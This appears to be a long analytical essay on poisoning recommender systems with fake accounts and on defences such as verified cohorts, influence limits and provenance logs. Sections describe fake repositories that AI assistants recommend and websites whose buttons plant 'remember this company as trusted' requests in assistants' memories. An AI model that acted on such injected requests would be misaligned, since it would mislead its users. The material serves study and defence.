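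The best-documented criminal case involves music. In September 2024, *A musician siphoned $10 million in royalties after using AI* (Neumeister, 2024) reported charges against Michael Smith of North Carolina over hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and billions of streams. On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. According to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, the scheme ran from 2017 to 2024, and Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. VICE's *North Carolina Man Must Pay Back the Millions He Acquired* calls the case the first federal criminal case over streaming fraud in the United States.

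Smith estimated that the bots could produce about 661,440 streams a day at the peak, worth more than $1.2 million a year, according to Music Business Worldwide, which cites the Justice Department. That is about 241 million streams a year at half a cent each.

According to prosecutors, Smith used thousands of accounts to spread plays over hundreds of thousands of songs because streaming services would have noticed an unusual number of plays for one song (The Washington Times, 2026). With 200,000 songs, 661,440 daily streams come to about three plays per song each day. A promotion attack instead concentrates as much activity as possible on one target. Smith's pattern fits an attempt to collect royalties without attracting attention, and the songs could earn money without reaching any genuine listener.

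The fake plays may still have affected recommenders if the services trained on them. Accounts that play only one person's catalogue would mainly link those songs to each other, so the recommender would suggest them mostly to other fake accounts. To reach real listeners, the bots would also have to play music that real people like, much as fake users in the simulations rate popular films. The charge concerned money, so prosecutors did not need to show that any recommendation had changed.

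Payments are also easier to audit than recommendations. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which distributes certain streaming royalties in the United States, says it identified the fraud early, challenged Smith and prevented some royalties from being diverted. Musicians whose song loses its place in recommendation lists to a promoted one have no comparable record or statement to check.

### Software with a false history

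GitHub is a website where programmers publish software projects, called repositories. Visitors can judge a repository by its stars (similar to bookmarks), forks (copies made by other people) and commits (the recorded history of changes), all of which attackers can fake.

In *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware*, the developer Orchid (2026) describes finding a malicious copy of their own project through a web search. Google listed the original, but Bing listed the copy, which was under another account. It had the same name, description, commit history and listing of Orchid as a contributor, except that the description now linked to a malicious file. The operators renewed this change every few hours, which would make the project look freshly maintained. A convincing commit history is therefore poor evidence of who published a repository. GitHub removed two such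 copies about six weeks after Orchid reported them.

The security firm Island found a similar operation aimed partly at AI systems. Its report *AgentBaiting* (July 2026) counted about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI agents. These fake add-ons appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues, and the whole operation recorded more than 14 million downloads. Techzine reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggested some of the repositories in controlled tests, and that Island could not determine whether people or indexing software had added the catalogue entries. If it was software, one false repository could gain several listings that look like independent endorsements.

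In October 2026 Island reported another campaign with 88 repositories. The attackers kept the software working and faked stars, forks and development histories (Neely, 2026, *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)*). One of the repositories was an unofficial add-on for the online shop software Shopify. When Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best options of this kind, its top recommendations included the add-on. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above search results, also mentioned it.

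The researchers used a fresh session without logging in, so no earlier conversation or stored memory could explain the answer. ChatGPT may have searched the web and found the repository's page, which would not require any change to the language model. A search engine may have ranked the page highly because the repository appeared popular. The repository's description may also have matched the question well, regardless of its stars. Neely notes that Island could not say which signal caused the recommendation, or whether the attackers had AI systems in mind.

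To separate these explanations, researchers could publish harmless projects with similar descriptions, vary their apparent popularity, and ask the same question many times with web search on and off. If recommendations varied with apparent popularity, that would suggest the fake signals influenced them. If a project was still recommended without web search, that would point to the training data. The October test shows that a repository with a false history can reach an AI system's recommendations, but one session cannot show how often this happens.

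### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Microsoft (2026) investigated companies that tried to place recommendations in the memories of individual users' AI assistants, whereas the misleading material in the Island cases was on public pages. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests contained complete advertising copy.

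Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses. They spanned more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools that promise website owners more mentions in AI answers. The maker of one such tool, CiteMET, told de Wet (*Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, 2026) that the word "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

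Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but the evidence does not show that any shared model changed. A successful request adds a note to one user's memory and does not affect other users' assistants, so it resembles hijacking a single user's history. It would become poisoning only if an operator later trained a model on the affected conversations.

The count of 31 companies also includes attempts that may not have worked. For an attempt to succeed, a user has to click the link, and the assistant has to store the note, retrieve it later and act on it. If each of these four steps succeeded half the time, one in 16 links received would change an answer. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its researchers could no longer reproduce some of the earlier behaviour. The count probably underestimates how many companies tried, because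 a search of email traffic misses website buttons whose links nobody emailed.

Users can detect this kind of manipulation more easily than a poisoned recommender, because many assistants let them read and delete stored memories. Microsoft also suggests that organisations search their records for clicks on such links. Comparing those clicks with the stored memories would show how often attempts succeed. Asking an assistant the same questions before and after deleting the note would show whether the note had changed its recommendations.

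### Why removal figures do not count what was missed

TikTok reported removing more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day, according to *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site. Antipov notes that this is not a count of bots, since people operate some of the fake accounts by hand.

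The number removed depends on how many fake accounts exist and on what share of them the platform catches:

accounts removed = fake accounts × recall

TikTok's published total of 86 million removals doesn't show how many fake accounts remain. If TikTok caught 99% of them, fewer than one million would be left, but if it caught half, another 86 million would be. For the same reason, a rise in removals from one quarter to the next could mean better detection, more attacks or both.

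Removal counts also give every account equal weight. An account deleted minutes after registration may never have influenced anything. By contrast, TikTok described a network run from Kazakhstan in which six accounts had gathered almost 493,000 followers. Antipov argues that the millions of removals may consist largely of mass spam, which automatic systems find quickly, while a few carefully prepared accounts can work for months. TikTok's reports on covert influence networks list countries and the numbers of accounts and followers, but they don't make clear how many people saw the posts before removal or how long each network had gone unnoticed.

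A platform could estimate how many fake accounts it misses by investigating a random sample of the accounts that remain. If 50 out of 10,000 turned out to be fake, a service with a billion accounts would have about five million undetected fakes. Any fake account that fooled the investigators would be counted as genuine, which would lower the estimate.

Another way to estimate the total number of fake accounts is to compare the results of two independent detectors, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one detector finds 1,000 fake accounts, the other finds 800, and 400 are on both lists. The first detector caught half of the accounts that the second found, so it probably caught about half of all fake accounts, which puts the total at about 2,000. The two lists together contain 1,400 accounts, so about 600 are missing. In practice, both detectors tend to find the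 same careless attackers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

### How a platform could tell whether its model changed

Even a perfect count of fake accounts would not show how they had changed a platform's recommendations. Outsiders can see some effects because related-item lists are public, as the tests on YouTube and Yelp demonstrated. They could record these lists before and after a platform removes a group of fake accounts, and compare the promoted items with similar ones that nobody promoted. They would need to know which accounts were removed, which items those accounts had targeted, and when the platform removed their data. Personal recommendations are much harder to study from outside because each user sees a different list.

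The platform can run a more direct test once its investigators have confirmed a set of fake accounts. It can train the model with and without those accounts' data and compare the recommendations that genuine users would receive. Researchers measure the effect of simulated attacks in the same way. The platform would have to repeat the comparison several times, since training varies between runs.

The test would miss undetected fake accounts. It would also understate the damage if the attack had led genuine users to click on the promoted item, because their clicks would be in both sets of training data. Records of which recommendations each user saw, and when, would help to identify these clicks. A platform could also give a small, randomly chosen group of users recommendations from a model that ignores suspicious data from the start, then compare what they see and click with what other users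 see and click.

Time-stamped records also matter for detection research. Yang and colleagues proposed looking for obscure items that suddenly gain many joint views, but could not test the idea because they had no data on when people viewed items. Publishing detailed logs in full could expose users' private behaviour, but totals alone would be useful. For each confirmed attack, a platform could report how long it lasted, how many times the service recommended the target, and how many of those recommendations disappear when the model is retrained without the fake accounts.

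## Verified cohorts and the price of a fake account

The limits that researchers have proved on poisoning weaken as the number of fake users grows, and the attacker chooses that number. A verified cohort makes a large number expensive. If an account has to pass a check before the recommender trusts its data, then

number of trusted fake accounts = attacker's budget / price of an account that passes

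The more a check raises the price of a fake account, the better it protects the recommender. But some genuine users fail the check or refuse to take it, and the recommender then learns little or nothing from them.

### Why a service has to check anyone

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed a network with no central authority, whose members know each other only through messages. Two members can prove that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time that one computer needs for one. This test is weak because a member whose computer is 50 times as powerful as the weakest in the network can pass as 50 members. Everyone must also receive the puzzles at once, or one computer can solve them in turn and pass as any number of members. Accepted members could instead vouch for new ones, but once enough fakes are accepted,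 they can vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that, except under unrealistic conditions, only a central authority that vouches for identities can rule out Sybil attacks. An online shop can act as that authority, which gives it an advantage over a network without one. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity.

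Most services rely on another organisation to limit fake accounts. A service that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to issue numbers sparingly, and one that asks for a passport relies on a government. Douceur warned that a seemingly unrelated change elsewhere can cause such a system to fail. Phone numbers have since become an example, because companies now sell virtual numbers to businesses by the thousand.

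### Seven checks

| Check | What an attacker needs | Genuine users it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A code sent to a working number | People who share a phone or keep their number private |
| Payment | A card, or the money for a fee | People without a card or spare money |
| Purchase | The product | People who borrowed it, received it as a gift or bought it elsewhere |
| Identity document | A forged, stolen or rented document | People without papers, and people who need to stay anonymous |
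| Account age | Patience, or somebody's old account | Newcomers |
| Recruited panel | An invitation from the operator | Almost everyone |
| Proof of personhood | One real person per account | People who cannot or will not take the test |

A recruited panel is a group of users whom the operator selects and invites, as a polling company does. Proof of personhood establishes that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, without necessarily identifying them. One proposal is to hold gatherings in many places at the same time and give each attendee one token. This meets Douceur's conditions unusually well, because everyone is tested simultaneously and nobody can attend two gatherings at once.

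Account age is the cheapest check for an operator to run and nearly the cheapest for an attacker to pass, since the attacker can register accounts today and use them next year. But the delay gives the operator more time to detect the fake accounts.

Making newcomers wait has a cost that Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out in a general model. Strangers meet in pairs, round after round, and can either cooperate or cheat. Anyone with a bad reputation can drop it by taking a new name, so a newcomer may be a known cheat. Veterans therefore treat newcomers badly some of the time, which makes a good name worth keeping. If the share of players who leave in each round is α, the average payoff is about

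1 − α/(2 − α)

times what full cooperation would bring. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does much better if a few players are malicious or make mistakes. When people stay for ten rounds on average, the loss is about 5%, and when they stay for four it is about 14%. By analogy, a recommender that ignores new accounts loses little if its users stay for years, but a lot if most of them leave within weeks.

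An entry fee lets a community trust newcomers immediately, but it affects rich and poor people differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, so it takes a $100 fee to deter a rich cheat as much as $1 deters a poor one. The best fee may exclude some honest people and still fail to stop the richest cheats. This problem applies to recommenders, where the cheat is often a business that can more easily afford the fee than a customer who wants to rate a film.

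### What fake accounts cost

Many services text a code to a new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for buyers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

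In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) measured the next stage of the market. Between September and November 2025, they compared prices for finished accounts and also bought fake engagement on seven platforms. The last two rows of the table give unit prices calculated from their totals.

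| What the money buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One verification, Japan | $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| One verification, Australia | $3.24 | University of Cambridge |
| One verification, United States | $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| One verification, United Kingdom | $0.10 | University of Cambridge |
| One verification for WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | University of Cambridge |
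| One verification for Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 | University of Cambridge |
| One finished account, VKontakte | €0.715 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| One finished account, Instagram | €0.008 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| One fake comment on an advert | €0.007 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
| 1,000 fake views on X | €0.06 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |

Verification is only one part of creating a fake account, and it can fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If the first vendor charged for failures, a verification priced at $0.26 would cost about $1.24 per success. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of number. Platforms can recognise many virtual numbers, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary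 customer's.

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. A Japanese verification costs about 19 times as much as an American one, so regulating phone companies can make fake accounts more expensive on services that weren't involved in the regulation. But an attacker can buy verifications wherever they are cheapest, unless the service requires a number from the user's own country. Vendors can also spread the cost of one SIM card across hundreds of platforms.

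An attacker does not need to own accounts, because vendors also sell the activity. In the StratCom experiment, about 30,000 accounts delivered more than 100,000 likes, comments, shares and other interactions. The experiment measured how much engagement arrived and how much the platforms later removed, but not whether recommendations changed. After five weeks, the platforms had removed half of the identified accounts. Five weeks is ample time for an account to influence a model that retrains every day.

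These prices also help measure a platform's defences, which is hard to do from removal counts. The market price of a fake account tends to rise when a platform makes accounts harder to create, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute higher prices partly to this. Demand can also raise prices. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of verifications rose an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp.

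### What $1,000 buys

Under user-level differential privacy, k fake accounts can multiply an attacker's gain by at most e^(kε), leaving δ aside. With a budget of B and a price of p per account, the limit is

e^(εB/p)

This example uses a budget of $1,000 and ε = 0.1. The first price is close to the American average for a verification. The second is an assumption about what a much stricter check might achieve, not a market price.

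| Price per account | Accounts | Largest possible increase in the attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 4,000 | e^400, which is no limit at all |
| $50 | 20 | e^2, or about 7.4 times |

At $50 per account, an item that starts on 0.15% of recommendation lists could reach at most 1.1% of them. Doubling the price of an account tightens this limit exactly as much as halving ε, and it adds no noise to the recommendations. Both defences are needed, because the 20 expensive accounts have no proved limit on their influence without differential privacy, and its guarantee has no practical value without the expensive check.

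The illustration assumes, perhaps too generously, that the operator can keep ε at 0.1 after restricting training to accounts that passed the check. If only a tenth of users pass, the scaling result by Chien and colleagues implies that the operator needs an ε of about 1 to keep the same error. Twenty fake accounts then give a limit of e^20, or about 500 million, and each account would have to cost $500 to bring the limit back to 7.4. A check that excludes nine in ten users therefore improves the guarantee only if it makes accounts more than ten times as expensive.

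Whether an attacker can afford enough fake accounts depends as much on their budget as on the price per account. Five thousand accounts at $50 each would cost $250,000. Michael Smith, whose streaming scheme had estimated royalties of more than $1.2 million a year, could have paid that, but someone promoting a self-published novel probably could not.

### Three ways to use a cohort

The strictest way to use a verified cohort is to train only on its data. Everyone else can still receive recommendations based on their own history, but the system doesn't learn from their ratings. The lost data matters least for popular items. If a tenth of users pass the check and they rate the same things as everybody else, an item with 5,000 ratings keeps about 500, but an item with five ratings has a 59% chance of losing them all. If one remains, a single dishonest member of the cohort can easily outweigh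 it. Cohort members also tend to differ from other users. People who have bought a camera may judge it differently from those who borrowed one, and long-standing users may share tastes that newcomers don't have.

A less drastic option is to keep all the data but give unverified accounts less weight. In the earlier example, five genuine users rate an item 2 stars and 50 fake ones rate it 5, for an average of 4.73. If only the genuine users are verified and each unverified rating counts for a tenth of a verified one, the average falls to 3.5, still far above the verified users' rating. At that weight, an attacker needs ten times as many accounts for the same effect, which raises the effective price of a $0.25 account to $2.50. If a verified account costs $50, an attacker looking for the cheapest influence will still buy unverified accounts until each counts for only 1/200 of a verified one,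 and by then the system is almost training on the cohort alone.

The third use keeps everyone's ratings and treats the cohort as a reference, for example by using its members' ratings to decide which other users to trust. O’Donovan and Smyth, in *Is Trust Robust?*, tested this on MovieLens 100K. Their recommender gave each user a trust score for each film, based on how often that user's rating would have correctly predicted other people's ratings of the film. It then ignored users with low scores and weighted the others by both trust and similarity. The fake users carried out an average attack to promote *Toy Story*. The table shows the prediction shift when they made up 15% of the profiles.

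| Whose ratings the system used to judge trust | Prediction shift (stars) |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 0.8 |
| Everyone's, including fake users' | About 1.5 |
| 100 profiles, chosen at random or for variety | About 0.6 |
| 100 genuine profiles | 0.2 |

Trust scores almost doubled the damage when fake users helped to set them. Every fake user gave *Toy Story* 5 stars, so they predicted each other's ratings perfectly and all earned high scores. When only 100 genuine profiles, about 13% of the training profiles, were used to set the scores, the same method cut the damage by three-quarters, even though the fake users were still in the data. Without an attack, every version with trust scores was more accurate than the recommender without them.

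Choosing the oldest accounts as judges also worked better than having no trust scores in the largest attack. O'Donovan and Smyth note that this choice should work as well as a genuine cohort against a sudden attack by new accounts. But they tested only one film, *Toy Story*, and one kind of attack, and the prediction error for the film still increased with the size of the attack under every method.

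A reference cohort can be much smaller than one that supplies all the training data, so the operator can verify its members more strictly. It could also supply the clean sample that PORE needs to calculate its guarantee. It is least informative about obscure items, because a cohort of 1% of users will contribute, on average, half a rating to an item that 50 people have rated. The operator could ask cohort members for their opinions of such items.

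### Influence that an account has to earn

A recommender can check whether an account's ratings have been useful instead of checking who is behind the account. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises a method called the Influence Limiter, which borrows an idea from prediction markets. Each time somebody rates an item, the system records how the rating changed the prediction for a target user. If the target later rates the item, the system can tell whether the change made the prediction more accurate. Helpful changes earn the rater credit, and harmful ones reduce it.

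A new rater starts with credit of c/n, where n is the largest number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand and c is the total damage the operator will accept. A rater's remaining credit limits the harm each rating can do. Each account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good, so n fake accounts can do net damage of at most c to one target user's predictions, summed over all items. This limit holds whatever the share of honest users. A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

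Genuine newcomers also start with almost no credit, so the system discards much of the information in their first ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost per rater grows only with log(n/c). If credit doubles with every helpful rating and c is 1, a rater needs about four helpful ratings to earn a full unit of credit when the system guards against 20 fake accounts, and about 12 when it guards against 4,000. Raising the price of an account from $0.25 to $50 would therefore reduce the number of ratings each genuine rater needs by only about eight. Under differential privacy, the same price increase produced a useful limit where there had been none.

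They also proved that every method with this kind of guarantee must discard a similar amount of information in the worst case. A lucky guesser and a well-informed rater look alike until both have rated many items, so a system that restrains one must also restrain the other. The loss grows without bound as n grows. No useful recommender can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, so an operator has to make accounts at least somewhat scarce.

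The guarantee has two gaps that matter for promotion. It covers only the immediate effect of a rating on a prediction, so an attacker might mislead the system in ways that cause errors later. The limit c also applies separately to each target user or group of users who get the same recommendations, so on a service with a million users, a small error for each user could still be worth paying for.

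#### DSybil

Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, designed a method for items that are simply good or bad, such as news stories or downloaded files. Votes can only be in favour. For each reader, the system keeps separate trust scores for all the voters and works as follows:

1. Every voter starts with no trust.
2. If some item's voters have enough trust between them, the system recommends that item. Otherwise it picks one at random.
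3. If a randomly picked item turns out to be good, any of its voters who had no trust share a small fixed amount, and the system then doubles the trust of all its voters.
4. If a recommended item turns out to be bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

A voter gains no trust by supporting a good item that already has enough trusted votes, so fake users cannot build up trust by voting for items that would have succeeded anyway.

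A crowd of fake voters makes each newcomer's share of trust tiny, but a voter who keeps finding good items soon makes up for this by repeated doubling. The proved limit on bad recommendations is proportional to

D × log₂(4 × (honest voters + fake voters per item))

where D is the smallest number of like-minded voters who between them cover most of the good items. The logarithm is about 22 with a million fake voters on each item and about 35 with ten billion, so ten thousand times as many fakes raise the limit by only about 60%. This doesn't contradict Resnick and Sami. DSybil can face any number of fake accounts over time, but its limit still depends on how many vote for one item, and it rises without end as that number does.

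Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of votes from Digg, a site where readers vote for news stories. With ten billion fake voters and an average of 1,239 honest ones on every story, about 12% of recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% if the reader had used the system for a day before the attack, and to 4% after a month. To limit fake voters to ten billion, Yu and colleagues suggest requiring every voting account to spend one minute a week on a computational puzzle once an item has very many votes. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a million hijacked computers could support about ten billion accounts.

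DSybil suits users who try many items and give feedback on them. Somebody who reads 20 stories a day soon gives the system enough feedback, but somebody who buys a camera every five years never will. DSybil also cannot handle five-star ratings. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes another protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user, and this one lets groups with incompatible tastes use the same system.

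### Real customers who sell their reviews

Checks on accounts assume that a real customer gives an honest opinion. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies a market in which this assumption fails. Sellers recruit people in large private Facebook groups. A recruit buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price, sometimes with an extra payment. The buyer is a real person who bought the product, so they pass a purchase check and would also pass a passport or phone number check.

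He et al. collected data on these groups by hand and tracked the products' ratings, reviews and sales ranks on Amazon. Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in the average rating and the number of reviews. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that the manipulation had a large causal effect on sales. They did not measure whether Amazon's recommender changed, but a recommender that learns from ratings or purchases would receive misleading data from both the recruited reviewers and the genuine customers they attracted.

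Passing a purchase check also costs a product's own seller less than it costs anyone else. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs the seller $6 to make and ship, and earns the platform a $3 fee. The seller receives $17, refunds the buyer's $20 and pays the buyer another $5, so the net cost, including the $6, is $14. A rival who paid somebody to buy the same product and criticise it would spend $25. Purchase checks therefore protect better against demotion than against promotion. With $1,000, the seller could fund about 71 verified purchases, and at ε = 0.1 differential privacy would limit the resulting change in the probability of any outcome to a factor of about 1,200.

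The market is still active. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), an October report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes sellers and business owners who offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google Maps. Specialised websites coordinate similar work by individuals or bots, and review brokers have kept pace with attempts to detect them. Osborne adds that honest sellers who see no other remedy are tempted to buy reviews too.

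Osborne also asks whether platforms want to stop the practice, since a fake purchase can earn the platform a fee. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake ones up. The Bureau has so far made no finding against Amazon. If the incentive exists, it weakens the case for letting the platform alone decide who counts as verified.

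A recruited panel is harder to corrupt in this way, as long as its membership stays secret. If the panel contains 1% of customers and a seller recruits 500 people at random through Facebook, only about five of them will be on the panel, and the seller won't know which. Platforms could also penalise sellers. Osborne proposes ranking products with fake reviews lower in search results, which would put the seller's business at risk as well as the accounts. But a seller could then buy fake reviews for a rival's product to push it down the results, so the platform would need evidence of who had paid.

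### Rented and hijacked accounts

People who sell reviews rent out their accounts for a single task. Others may lend a login or a passport for longer. An attacker can also hijack an account without the owner's cooperation, and the account keeps whatever verification the owner completed. An old account with real purchases may also be in the recommender's most trusted group.

Yu and colleagues count bribed and stolen accounts as fake, and explain that even strict verification may not be enough because, on average, perhaps 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any one item. An attacker with one account on each of 100,000 infected computers could therefore outvote the honest users of a service with 10 million or even 100 million members. Under DSybil, bribing a useful voter does no more harm than adding one fake voter, unless the bribed voter was one of the few who covered many good items.

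Under the Influence Limiter, a stolen account can do harm up to the full credit its owner has earned. The guarantee still holds because it covers only harm net of the owner's earlier help, but users still see the bad recommendations. An operator could limit the harm by capping credit or letting it expire, although this would discard more information from the best raters.

User-level differential privacy limits a hijacked account's influence just as it limits any other fake account's, but PORE's guarantee does not cover hijacking. Repeating a check, such as when someone logs in from a new device, makes hijacking harder but does not stop an owner who is willing to help the attacker.

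### Checking people without identifying them

Identity checks create a record that links a person's name to what they watch, read and buy. Yu and colleagues note that asking for passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns and scares users away. The users who leave are unlikely to be a random sample. Friedman and Resnick give the example of support forums for people with AIDS, which could not function without some anonymity. A bookshop that based its recommendations only on verified customers' ratings might lose the ratings of people who read about illness, debt or divorce, and so recommend worse books to readers in the same position.

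Anonymous credentials are a partial answer. They let people prove that they passed a check without revealing who they are. Friedman and Resnick described a version in which each person gets one lasting pseudonym per service. It uses a blind signature, a way of signing a message without seeing it:

1. The user creates a pseudonym, disguises it mathematically and sends it to an issuer, along with proof of identity.
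2. The issuer checks that this person has not already had a pseudonym for this service, then signs the disguised version.
3. The user removes the disguise. The signature remains valid on the pseudonym underneath.
4. The service checks the signature and opens an account under the pseudonym.

Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The issuer knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one, and the service sees the pseudonym without learning whose it is. Users should wait a random period before using the pseudonym, because the issuer could otherwise guess the link from the timing.

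A banned cheat cannot come back with a second credential, as they could with cheap pseudonyms. But this also locks out genuine users who lose their keys or whom the service bans by mistake, so the system needs a way to replace credentials without letting cheats collect several. The issuer could also secretly create extra pseudonyms, so Friedman and Resnick suggest regular audits.

Operators also have to decide how widely one pseudonym should apply. If it covers many services, all of them can recognise a user with a record of cheating, but they can also link an honest user's reading history across services. A separate pseudonym for each service makes activity on different services harder to link, but it also lets a cheat banned from one start again on the next.

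Credentials do not stop people from selling their accounts or reviews. Someone could collect several pseudonyms by borrowing other people's identities, though Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs. The Amazon review market suggests that many people will at least sell a review for a free product.

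## Provenance logs for tracing and removing bad data

Account checks let some attackers through, and the operator may discover this only months later, after many models have trained on the false data. A provenance log lets the operator trace that data to its source and to the models that used it.

### What one record has to hold

An ordinary training table holds a user, an item, and a rating or click. Tracing an attack takes more information about each event.

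| Field | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Account | To find everything else the account did |
| Time | To find sudden bursts, and to separate what a hijacked account did before and after the theft |
| Client (device, app version, network) | To link accounts that one attacker runs from the same equipment |
| Verification status at the time | To know which checks the account had passed when it acted |
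| Route to the item (search, outside link, recommendation) | To find genuine clicks that happened only because a poisoned model recommended the item |
| Hash or signature | To detect later changes to the record |
| Model versions trained on the event | To know which models need repair |

Some of these fields are easier to fake than others. An attacker can make a browser report a false device, but the service records the time of arrival using its own clock. The service can also check a claimed route against its records of the recommendations it sent.

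If each event's record listed every model version trained on it, a service that retrains daily would add 365 versions a year to every old event's record. It is simpler to give each event a batch number and record which batches each model used.

### Making later changes visible

An intruder or a dishonest employee could alter the log to hide an attack. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a record into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the record produces a completely different one. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

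h_i = H(h_{i−1}, record i)

Suppose a hash-chained log has 1,000 records and an intruder changes record 400. To hide the change, the intruder has to recalculate that record's hash and the 600 after it, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone beyond the intruder's reach keeps a copy of a later hash, such as number 1,000. An auditor who stores one hash per hour can also tell which hour contains the first altered record, but restoring the original record requires a backup.

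Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, designed a fuller system at Microsoft. They extended an earlier tool for authenticating photos and videos to cover datasets, software and trained models. The system, VAMP, works as follows:

1. The creator of a dataset calculates hashes of its contents and lists them in a manifest, a file that describes the dataset.
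2. The creator signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a named person or organisation.
3. VAMP stores the manifest and enters it, or its hash, in a tamper-evident ledger. The ledger returns a receipt that proves the entry exists.
4. Before training, the model's builder checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the data and software.
5. After training, the builder signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of everything that went into it.

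Every processing step, such as decompressing a file or adapting an existing model, can have its own manifest that points to the step's inputs. Anyone with access can then trace a model back to its original sources. The ledger also preserves the order of entries. Signatures alone don't guarantee this order, because a signer can set their clock to the wrong time. For large datasets, VAMP hashes the file in chunks, so the training program can check each chunk as it reads it.

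Stokes and colleagues implemented VAMP as a web service but report no poisoning experiment. VAMP detects changes made to a dataset after its creator signs it, but fake ratings enter before then, so a recommender's operator would sign them along with the genuine ones. VAMP was also not designed for recommenders, whose data grow constantly and shrink when users delete their histories. An operator would need manifests for small batches of events and an index from each batch to the models that used it, because VAMP's pointers run only from models to data.

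### Testing data by source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, used provenance to find the bad data itself. Their team at IBM studied classifiers that learn from many devices, such as sensors, some of which an attacker controls. The attacker wants to make the classifier less accurate overall and cannot forge the record of which device sent what. If some data are known to be genuine, the method has four steps:

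1. Divide the remaining, untrusted data into groups with the same source, such as a device or an account.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without one of the groups.
3. Compare their accuracy on the trusted data, and discard the group if the model without it does better.
4. Repeat for every other group.

An older method, RONI, tests data points individually. Testing whole groups makes the damage easier to see and needs fewer rounds of training.

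In the first experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 1,000 training points, which cut accuracy by about 20% without a defence. The provenance method needed at least 120 trusted points to help. With 280, the model was almost as accurate as one trained only on unpoisoned data. The next table shows the results as the attacker took over more devices, each contributing 50 points. Random guessing would score 50%.

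| Devices under attack | No defence | RONI | Provenance method | Honest data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

The method helped most against large attacks. Against the smallest one it did slightly worse than no defence, probably because it discarded honest devices. The figures are also erratic. In a test with 100 points per device, for example, the method stopped helping once the attacker controlled half the devices. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the method worked well with 90 trusted examples, while RONI needed at least 120.

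Baracaldo and colleagues also proposed a version for operators with no trusted data. It randomly splits each source's data between a training set and an evaluation set. When testing a source, it excludes that source's data from the evaluation set, because poisoned evaluation data could hide the harm done by poisoned training data. They illustrated this in a small simulation with 200 genuine points and 30 poisoned ones. With the suspect source still in the evaluation set, removing its training data appeared to lower accuracy from 82% to 78%, so the poison went undetected. With the source removed from both sets, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. This simulation is the only result for this version, and they left a fuller evaluation to future work.

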